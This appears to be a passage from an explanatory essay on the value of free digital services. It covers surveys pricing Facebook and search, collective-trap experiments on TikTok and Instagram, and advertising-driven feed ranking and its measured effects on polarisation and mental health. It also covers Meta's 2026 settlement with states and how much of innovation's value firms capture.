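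People have a reason to answer honestly because their answer cannot change the size of the offer. Someone who would leave for $40 gains nothing by refusing $50, and may miss a deal worth $10. Pooling results from 2016 and 2017, the researchers estimated that half of the users would accept an offer of $42.17, with a margin of error from about $33 to $54. More than a fifth of the users offered $1,000 turned it down.

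The team valued phone cameras in a similar way, with 213 students at a Dutch university. Each student named the lowest price they would accept to go a month without their phone's cameras, and the researchers drew a random price. One in fifty students had their choice carried out. If the price drawn was higher than the one the student had named, the researchers covered the phone's cameras with signed tape that would break if peeled off. The median price was about €68, but with so few students the true figure could be anywhere from €34 to €137.

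All of these sums measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment that would persuade someone to give a thing up. Willingness to pay, the most the same person would pay to get it, tends to be lower, because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for, and most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The economist W. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two amounts can differ greatly even for perfectly rational people when the thing has no substitute.

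The difference between what people could pay for a service and what they would ask to give it up matters most for the services they rely on most. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the research began, the median user would need to be paid $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. Someone who earns $35,000 could not pay the total of $29,592, but might well ask for that much, since losing search and email could mean losing a job. These figures came from surveys in which nobody had to give anything up. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), an economist's post on Marginal Revolution, calls the search figure hard to believe and puts the value of digital maps to the writer close to zero, mostly because the writer does not know how to use them.

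Estimates vary widely even for Facebook, where researchers did pay people to leave. *How much is social media worth* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) reports three auctions in which the average user wanted more than $1,000 to leave for a year. The median of $42.17 a month comes to only $506 a year. This is partly because a few devoted users who ask for thousands raise the average but not the median.

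### What Facebook adds to growth

GDP-B stands for GDP plus the benefits of new and free goods. In the simpler of two methods, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied $506 by the 202 million Americans who used Facebook in 2017 and added the result, $102 billion, to that year's GDP of $19.39 trillion. They added nothing to 2003 GDP, because Facebook did not exist yet. With this adjustment, the economy grew by 29.50% after inflation between the two years instead of 28.82%, or about 0.05 percentage points more a year.

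Their other method also counts the surplus of people who would have paid more than the median. It treats Facebook as though it had been on sale in 2003 at a price so high that nobody would have used it. They estimated this price at $2,152 a year, which raises Facebook's contribution to growth to 0.11 percentage points a year. The result is sensitive to that price. Using $780 raises average growth only from 1.83% a year to 1.84%, while using $8,126 raises it to 2.20%. Both of these prices came from methods that the researchers considered and set aside.

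In an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain from better smartphones at about 0.63 points a year, several times Facebook's 0.11. But the calculation they show covers only cameras and gives 0.21 points. It applies the answers of the 213 students to about 12 million Dutch smartphone users, so even the smaller figure is a rough guess. Facebook's gain is about a fourteenth of the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004.

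### Ten services in 13 countries

The largest study of this kind, *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), comes partly from Facebook's owner, Meta. Four of the eight people who wrote it worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. Meta employees designed the survey, ran it and analysed the data. The two outside academics who led the work had previously accepted unrestricted gifts from the company. Meta had an obvious interest in a high estimate, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

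The survey offered each of 39,717 Facebook users a single amount, between $5 and $100, to leave Facebook for a month. The researchers carried out about 2% of the choices and paid 113 people some $14,400 in total. Of those offered $5, 81% refused, as did 24% of those offered $100. The median value users placed on a month of Facebook was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

Respondents compared the other nine services, which included Google Search, YouTube, WhatsApp and TikTok, without having to give any of them up. They saw three items at a time and picked the most and the least valuable. The items also included sums of money and "meeting friends in person". The researchers used Facebook's price to convert these choices into dollar values. If the answers implied that search was worth three times as much as Facebook, a user who valued Facebook at $31 would value search at $93.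 Google Search ranked first, ahead of meeting friends, so respondents may not have seriously imagined a month without either.

By this method the ten services are worth $2.52 trillion a year to users in the 13 countries, or nearly 6% of the countries' combined GDP. Facebook accounts for $246 billion of that, or $284 billion by another figure in the same paper. The other nine-tenths or so of the total therefore depends on the rankings, which were made with no money at stake.

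People in poorer neighbourhoods valued Facebook at about the same dollar amount as people in richer ones, so it was worth more relative to their incomes. At $31 a month, or $372 a year, Facebook is worth 1.9% of a $20,000 income but under 0.5% of an $80,000 income. Poorer countries also gained more relative to GDP per person, with the value of the ten services as a share of GDP per person falling by about 2.1 percentage points for every extra $10,000. When each country counted equally, the fall was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

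Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that free online services reduce inequality in how well off people are. This conclusion is plausible for people who use the services, and it supports Gore's and Zuckerberg's hopes of broad benefit better than most of the evidence on pay does. But the study included no countries in Africa or South Asia, and the poorest it covered were Mexico and Romania. It also left out everyone who was not on Facebook, about 40% of the population in the average country, and people who cannot afford an internet connection do not benefit from using free websites.

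### Quitting alone or quitting together

All of these estimates are based on how much one person would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply $506 by 202 million Facebook users, which gives the total for 202 million people each leaving on their own, a very different situation from a country without Facebook. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured the difference for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*, December 2025).

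A collective trap is a product that people use because others do, though many users would prefer that it did not exist. For example, a student called Maya might be on a campus where nearly everyone uses TikTok. If she used it too, four weeks there would be worth $24 less to her than four weeks on a campus without TikTok, because it would take up her evenings. If she were the only one who didn't use it, they would be worth $79 less than on the campus without TikTok, because she would miss the jokes and gossip.

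If Maya quits TikTok alone, she drops from −$24 to −$79, so she would have to be paid $55 to quit. An economist using the standard method would record a consumer surplus of $55. If everyone quits, she rises from −$24 to zero, so she would pay up to $24 to have everyone quit. By the standard method, a hundred students like Maya would appear to get $5,500 of benefit from TikTok, even though they would be $2,400 better off without it.

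The $55 and the $24 are the average answers of the TikTok users in the experiment. Bursztyn and colleagues recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 and gave each user three choices. In the first, the student would quit alone for four weeks. In the second, the student would quit after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at the university to quit for money. In the third, one randomly chosen student would decide whether everyone's account stayed active or nobody's did.

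| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment a user wanted after the researchers had asked the others to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Average sum a non-user would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

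To measure how much a student would pay for everyone to quit, the researchers offered the deciding student money to leave all the accounts running. A student who turned down $20 and had them switched off was, in effect, paying $20. A decider who went back to the app early would end the exercise and get nothing. The other students would receive just enough to make up for their loss, so the decider did not have to worry about harming them. Turning down money probably hurts less than paying out of pocket, so students may really be willing to pay less than these sums.

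The second choice shows why such a trap is hard to escape. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok after most of their classmates had supposedly left, perhaps because they liked being among the few who still had it. Maya would vote to shut TikTok down, but if the others merely promised to quit, she would be tempted to stay. The others would be tempted too, and the agreement would soon fail.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram and TikTok users who wished for a world without the platform why they still used it. Of these, 76% of the Instagram users described a fear of missing out. Among the TikTok users, 40% did, and 33% described something like addiction. Studies that paid people to leave Facebook and then measured their mood and politics have a related difficulty, because the volunteers left while most of their friends stayed.

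The evidence that users would prefer everyone to quit is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median TikTok user would have paid about $10 for everyone to quit, while the median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 in compensation if everyone did. The Instagram average is negative because the users who disliked it felt strongly. The figure for people who did not use Instagram comes from only 25 students.

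The researchers had told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never reached that share, so it never took place. They admit that this came close to deception. On average, students in the Instagram experiment gave it a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen for everyone to quit. That is somewhat reassuring, but students were still guessing what a campus would be like if everyone quit, which none of them had seen.

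### Do the students stand for everyone?

The students who took part probably liked social media less than other students. Taking part meant handing over an account name and screenshots of phone use, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed. Among Instagram users who agreed, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. When the two groups are weighted by size, about 47% of all the Instagram users approached preferred a world without it, which is still a large share for a product that people choose to use every day.

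Students also value these services differently from older people, though nobody knows by how much. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (Collis and Eggers, 2022) reports that when the team behind the original Facebook experiments repeated them at a large European university, the median student wanted €97 a month to give up Facebook, about twice as much as the median American user. The students may have valued Facebook more because all their friends were on it, which would also make being left out more unpleasant.

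In a policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues accept that older adults may fear missing out less and use social media more for information. They still expect the effect to exist outside colleges, but at a different size. Some of them have since founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media, so they too have a commercial interest in their conclusion.

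The result does not seem to extend to navigation apps. The researchers ran the same experiment on them with 272 students, and the average student wanted to be paid in return for everyone losing the apps. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. This makes it unlikely that the students were simply hostile to big technology companies, or that the wording of the questions pushed them towards a negative answer.

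Nobody has run the experiment on search or email. Search probably resembles maps, because I lose little when my neighbour looks something up. Email is harder to judge. Someone without it would struggle to apply for a job or deal with a bank, so much of the $8,414 could be the cost of being the only person without it. But if everyone lost email, people would go back to letters and telephone calls, and I doubt many would pay to make that happen.

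In the 13-country study, TikTok, Instagram, Twitter and Snapchat were the four lowest-ranked of the ten services, so together they can hardly account for more than four-tenths of the $2.52 trillion. Even if the harm from these four equalled the benefit the study counted for them, the total would stay positive. But Facebook and WhatsApp, which ranked higher, are also networks that people may join because others have, and nobody has yet asked their users what they would pay for everyone to leave.

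## How did advertising shape what social platforms show people?

Google, Instagram and TikTok are free to use because advertisers pay for them. Each is a platform, a company that connects users, sellers, workers or advertisers online and sets the terms between them. The evidence on whether advertising changed what people see on these platforms is much stronger than the evidence on whether those changes harmed them.

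### A warning from Google's founders

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page were Stanford graduate students with a new search engine called Google. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they criticised their rivals' reliance on advertising, which they expected to make search engines "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, when they searched Google for "cellular phone", the top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. A company that sold advertisements to phone makers would have trouble defending that result. Brin and Page also noted that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want.

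Google began selling advertisements on a large scale in 2000, when investors wanted revenue and the dot-com boom was ending. Its founders, Brin and Page, had feared that advertising would bias search results towards advertisers' products, and Google partly addressed this by labelling advertisements and keeping them apart from the results. Its revenue grew from about $19 million in 2000 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Social platforms developed a different bias, towards posts that attract large audiences, because an advertiser such as a shoe company rarely cares which posts surround its advertisement as long as many people are looking.

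### Washington leaves it to the companies

The telecommunications law that provoked Barlow's declaration in 1996 also contained Section 230, which remained in force long after the Supreme Court struck down the law's indecency rules a year later. Under Section 230, someone libelled in a Facebook post can generally sue only the person who wrote it, whereas someone libelled on a newspaper's letters page can also sue the newspaper. Congress was responding to a New York court that had held an online service responsible for a user's post, partly because the company removed other posts. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

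Companies' freedom to collect data helps explain why social platforms chose advertising over subscriptions. It is a better explanation than Section 230, which made it possible to host millions of strangers' posts without checking each one first but protects subscription sites just as well. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which Clinton and Gore issued in July 1997, began its principles with "The private sector should lead". Its approach to privacy relied mainly on codes of conduct that companies wrote for themselves. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, told Congress that this had not worked well enough and asked for a privacy law. Congress had protected children under 13 in 1998 but did not pass a general privacy law.

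By then advertising firms could already track people across the web. In 1994 the browser company Netscape had introduced the cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Firms such as DoubleClick placed their own cookies on many sites and could see which of those sites a person visited. Facebook knew more, since its users told it their age, home town and interests, and from 2007 it let advertisers choose an audience by such details.

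The hands-off policy probably made this easier, but it can't be the whole explanation. The European Union had a data-protection law from 1995, and Europeans still got much the same targeted advertising from the same American companies. A network also becomes more useful with each person who joins, so charging even a dollar a month would have slowed its growth and left room for a free rival.

### From an auction to a feed

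When a user opens an app, the platform automatically auctions the chance to show that person an advertisement. Suppose a wedding-dress shop will pay $1 for each click and a bank will pay $5. The user has just announced her engagement, and the platform predicts a 2% chance that she will click on the shop's advertisement and a 0.3% chance that she will click on the bank's. A thousand such showings are worth $20 to the shop and $15 to the bank. The shop wins and pays just enough to beat the bank, which is $15 per thousand showings, or 75 cents a click.

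If the platform did not know about the engagement, it might estimate the shop's chance at 0.1%. A thousand showings would then be worth only $1 to the shop, so the bank would win and pay $1. Knowing about the engagement therefore raises the platform's revenue fifteenfold. Real auctions follow the same principle but are more complicated. Facebook, for example, also considers whether users seem to dislike an advertisement.

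At $15 per thousand views, each advertisement shown earns the platform 1.5 cents. A user who sees one a minute for 40 minutes brings in 60 cents a day. If better ranking keeps her for another four minutes, she brings in 6 cents more, or about $22 a year. With 200 million users like her, that is $4.4 billion a year, and showing the extra posts costs very little. The true gain would be smaller, because more space for advertisements lowers their price, but a company would still have good reason to hire many engineers to improve its ranking.

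Platforms use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, Facebook's early ranking aimed at clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site. Twitter, now X, published its ranking formula in April 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5, each multiplied by the predicted chance that the user would do it.

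Under the ranking formula, a photograph of a friend's baby that a user had a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to would score about 0.12. A political insult with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score about 0.42, so it would appear higher in the feed even though far fewer people would like it. The formula also subtracted a lot of points when users were likely to report a post or ask to see less of its kind, but people who reply in anger seldom do either.

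Subscription services also have a reason to use such a formula, since people who stop watching tend to cancel. Platforms do not always try to maximise the time people spend on them. Facebook reported in early 2018 that it had cut people's time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, mostly by showing fewer viral videos, and it then began to favour posts that friends would discuss. Documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed that Facebook's researchers had warned that the new ranking was spreading angrier posts, because angry posts prompt discussion.

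### Do users want what the ranking picks?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a platform that shows people angry posts is giving them what they want. Their study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

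The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people or posts normally vary. A rise of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people up about four places, and a rise of 0.5 SD about nineteen. The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose were angrier by 0.47 SD, and the political ones were more hostile to the other side by 0.24 SD. Reading them worsened people's opinion of their political opponents by 0.17 SD. Users valued the chosen tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but valued the political ones less, by 0.18 SD, so the ranking did not just reflect what users said they wanted from politics.

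Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that X's feed favours posts that clash with users' values, apparently because people argue with posts they dislike. A formula that counts one reply as much as 27 likes would be expected to do this. The problem was worse for left-leaning users.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed out of the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side, and it contained about as much abuse of the user's opponents as before. Asking people what they want could therefore leave them more satisfied and more certain that they are right, at least when there are only twenty or so tweets to choose from.

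### The 2020 experiments inside Facebook and Instagram

Neither of these studies followed people for long enough to learn whether the feed changed their politics. Meta let outside academics test this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American presidential campaign. The academics had final say over the analysis and took no money from Meta, which could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Iyer (2023) reports both judgements in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

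In an experiment reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users had either the normal feed or one that showed the newest posts first for three months. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the view that ranking keeps people there longer and so lets platforms sell more advertising. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content. They also saw more political posts on both platforms, and on Facebook the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, so Facebook's ranking had apparently been filtering out some of those posts. Their political views, knowledge and feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

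The comparison may have made Facebook look better than it should have. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that the company had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news by about a quarter. The feed treated as normal was therefore not quite the usual one. This weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources more than the finding about attitudes, because the newest-first feed did not change attitudes either.

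People also worry about echo chambers, in which users hear only from people who agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American user got about half of all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from the other side. They then reduced the like-minded share of what 23,377 users saw from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out any effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Users were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. Another experiment, which removed all reshared posts, reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not make them less hostile to their opponents.

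For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. People who left Facebook took less part in politics, by 0.17 standard deviations, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. That partly bears out Gore's promise about participation, though leaving had no clear effect on whether people voted. People who left also recognised fewer real news events. They seemed a little less likely to believe false stories, such as that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but that result could be chance.

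Polarisation hardly changed. Hostility to the other party fell by about 0.03 SD on each platform, too little to rule out chance after allowing for the number of tests. Leaving Facebook seemed to lower Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so an effect of that size would matter a great deal. The estimate narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they were right to say only that Facebook "may" have had this effect.

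Two years earlier, Allcott and Gentzkow had run a smaller experiment with Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer, published as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They randomised 2,897 Facebook users and paid one group to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. Those who left knew less about the news, as in the later experiment, but their views on political issues also became less polarised, by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that in a presidential year people hear so much about politics elsewhere that Facebook makes little difference. The issues in the two surveys also differed, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

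Researchers have also tested paid political advertising, which many people blamed for Trump's 2016 victory. According to a Cato Institute research brief, $1,000 of extra party spending on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 brought in at most 30 net votes. That may have been good value for a campaign, but the researchers judged the effect on political outcomes minimal at most.

### Turning X's ranking on

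All of these experiments took something away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also did the reverse. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. That summer, without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks.

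Among the 1,206 people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the newest-first feed. They were also 7.4 points more likely to dislike Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to Republican issues such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change. Among the larger group who started on the ranked feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these views.

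Compared with the newest-first feed, the ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal ones. New users of the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them. Someone who then switched the ranking off would still see those activists' posts, which may be why the Meta experiments found so little.

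That explanation is plausible but unproven. About three-quarters of the users had the ranked feed, which was the default. Those who chose the other feed were older, better educated and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but not for anything they couldn't observe, such as a liking for control. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, and was measured on one platform in one summer, a year before Musk endorsed Trump. Musk may not have caused the tilt, since earlier research had already found that the feed Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing posts.

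*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts attacking the other party or democratic norms and move them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this with how much such feelings usually change in the United States over roughly three years. As Milli and colleagues point out, moving hostile posts down did not make users like or share less, so a platform might be able to do it cheaply.

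| Experiment (all in the United States) | What changed | People | Effect on hostility to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook deactivation, 2018 | No Facebook for four weeks | 2,897 | Down 0.06 SD, possibly chance |
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | Newest posts first for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources for three months | 23,377 | None detected |
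| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | No Facebook or no Instagram for six weeks | 19,857 and 15,585 | Down 0.03 SD, possibly chance |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X's ranking on or off for seven weeks | 4,965 | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down on X for ten days | 1,256 | About 2 points out of 100, either way |

Only the experiment that singled out hostile posts clearly changed how people felt about their political opponents. Ranking as a whole also covers sport, jokes and friends' holidays, and political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020.

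### What an experiment on single users can miss

Experiments on individual users, like comparisons of regions with and without 3G, cannot detect a change that reaches everyone. Suppose Facebook makes people in a town pass on angrier stories, and everybody hears those stories at work whether or not they use Facebook. The whole town's hostility rises from 50 to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers who pay a few residents to quit will find that quitters and users both score 60, and will conclude that Facebook had no effect.

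Ranking can also change what people write. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislation. A politician who notices this will attack more often. Those attacks also appear in the newest-first feed, so comparing it with the ranked feed understates the effect of ranking. Politicians may have been ruder about each other anyway, but some have probably looked at their engagement figures.

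In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues that platforms amplify a small number of extreme voices, which misleads everyone about what the public thinks. Someone who leaves the platforms for six weeks probably keeps the view of the other party they formed over ten years. Van Bavel once shared the early hopes for social media but changed his mind after studying it.

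The missing effects needn't all be harmful. In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, people who left Facebook around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide came to think worse of other ethnic groups, chiefly in places where they had little offline contact with those groups. Facebook may have been the only place where they met members of those groups. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that should provide more evidence by asking more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their social media use for two weeks. The researchers planned to collect data throughout 2026 and have not published any results, withholding even those from the pilot so that other academics could try to predict the outcome.

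### Why small effects still count against the strongest claims

These objections are not a good reason to dismiss the experiments. According to figures that Allcott and colleagues cite, hostility between American partisans has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, or nearly 0.9 SD in total by 2020. Six weeks without Facebook reduced it by 0.03 SD, and by 0.06 at most. If what each user sees on Facebook were the main cause, six weeks without it would surely have reduced hostility by more. Facebook also did not exist for about the first 26 of those 42 years.

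Other evidence avoids the problem with single users by comparing whole groups and countries. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among Americans over 75, the group least likely to use the internet or social media. They later found that since the 1980s polarisation had fallen in several rich countries, including Germany and Sweden, where people also went online. These findings don't rule out that social media did damage only in combination with American parties and cable news, but in that case the parties and channels deserve a good part of the blame.

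Surveys cannot settle the matter. Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* reports a 2025 poll of 20,338 American adults, in which 57% of those who spent five hours or more a day on social media called democracy the best form of government, compared with 72% of those who used none. The heavy users are probably younger, and may already have been unhappier with politics. They were also more likely to think that ordinary citizens can influence events.

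Ranking for engagement pushes angry and hostile political posts up the feed, and on X it shifted some people's opinions. It probably adds somewhat to polarisation, perhaps more than experiments can measure, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause.

### Mental health

The best evidence that social media can harm mental health comes from Facebook's first two years, before it had much advertising. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other American colleges a few at a time. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used this gradual spread as a natural experiment. It drew on about 430,000 answers to a student health survey to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet.

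Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that severe depression became about 7% more common and anxiety disorders about 20% more common. The effect was strongest among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus while their classmates posted about parties. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so engagement ranking can hardly have caused most of the decline, and seeing other people's social lives may be enough to harm mental health.

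Studies that pay people to leave find smaller gains. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations (SD), and leaving Instagram by about 0.04 SD. NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks. Here's What Researchers Found* reports that the Facebook gain was largest among people over 35, and that the Instagram gain came mostly from women aged 18 to 24. According to Northeastern University, the result's limits include self-rated mood and a higher dropout rate in one group than the other. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a French experiment during the 2022 presidential election, puts the average gain across such Facebook studies at 0.05 SD.

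PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review of trials that found no significant change in good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. Most of these trials lasted a few weeks and tested adults, while parents worry about children using social media for years. The World Happiness Report (2026) concludes that social media does not account for the large falls in young people's well-being in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. In Britain and Ireland, a girl's sense of belonging at school mattered about four times as much for her life satisfaction as her use of social media.

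### What Meta settled in August 2026

American states acted without waiting for researchers to agree. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its platforms are addictive and dangerous to children, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) gave the same sum but fewer states, perhaps counting only those in the case then at trial. *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) gave a higher sum. Even the largest figure is about a month of Meta's revenue, which was roughly $200 billion in 2025.

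The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the company agreed to change both apps as part of the settlement. The case concerned children and addictive design, so the settlement is not evidence about polarisation, elections or the use of adults' data for advertising. Because Meta settled, the court never ruled on whether its designs had harmed anyone. Companies sometimes settle cases they might have won, though Meta's lawyers seem to have been worried, given that the settlement was $17.1 billion.

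The changes include time limits for teenagers, and Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt them too. If TikTok doesn't, teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead, and advertisers will follow them.

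## Who took the money that platforms made?

Economists have reason to doubt that platform companies kept most of the value the internet created, despite revenues as large as Meta's. In 2004 William Nordhaus of Yale estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of what their innovations are worth to society, which leaves 98% for everyone else. If that still holds, technology's promise of broad benefit has mostly been kept. But Nordhaus's data stop in 2001, three years before Facebook opened, and "everyone else" includes taxi drivers who lost fares as well as passengers who got cheaper rides.

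### How Nordhaus got to 2%

If a company finds a way to make a $10 shirt for $8 and rivals copy it at once, competition pushes the price down to $8 and buyers get the whole saving. If the company can keep rivals from copying it, it might charge $9 and keep half. Economists can therefore estimate the innovators' share from the gap between falling costs and falling prices, which appears as extra profit when productivity rises. Nordhaus did this for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and found that the gap was small. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and he judged that competition then reduced their share by about 20% a year.

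For example, suppose an invention permanently saves society $100 million a year. The inventor keeps $7 million in the first year and 20% less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9% a year, which makes later money count for less, the inventor's profits are worth about $26 million today and the savings about $1.2 billion. The inventor's share is therefore 2.2%, which is Nordhaus's figure.

Nordhaus used the estimate to ask whether investors had been sensible in the late 1990s. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives an example in which "new economy" firms make up 5% of output and their productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year. Society gains about $75 billion a year at first. The firms would have had to keep 90% of that gain to justify the $6 trillion that investors added to their value between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus was writing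 after the crash, so this was not a forecast. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators capture a tiny fraction of the gains.

Facebook's 2017 accounts offer a rough check on whether the platforms fit this pattern. The company took in about $18 billion from American advertisers, and about half of its worldwide revenue was operating profit, so its American profit was about $9 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the service was worth $102 billion to its American users that year. Facebook therefore kept about 8% of the combined $111 billion, thirteen years after it opened. If competition had reduced its share at Nordhaus's rate, it would have kept less than half a percent. Some of the profit came from Instagram, and Facebook had kept improving its service. But if the service is partly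 a collective trap, the $102 billion is too high and Facebook's real share was larger.

The difference is probably due to network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. A rival could copy Facebook's software, but users' friends would still be on Facebook. So 2% is a reasonable average for the postwar economy but a poor guide to a firm with this kind of protection. Users still seem to get most of the value Facebook creates.

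### Superstar firms and the share that goes to pay

Nordhaus's 98% also leaves out how workers fared relative to company owners. The share of business income that American workers received as pay and benefits fell from about 64% in the early 1980s to about 58% by 2012. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) connects this fall to the growth of a few very productive firms in each industry.

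A superstar firm tends to pay out less of its income in wages, because a software team costs much the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a million. Suppose small shops pay out 70% of their income in wages and a big online retailer pays out 40%. When the retailer has 10% of the market, wages make up 67% of the industry's income. When it has 40%, they make up 58%, although no firm has cut anyone's pay.

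American census records since 1982 fit this account. Sales became more concentrated, and labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. The fall came largely from business moving to firms where labour's share was lower. Autor and his colleagues found similar patterns in other countries.

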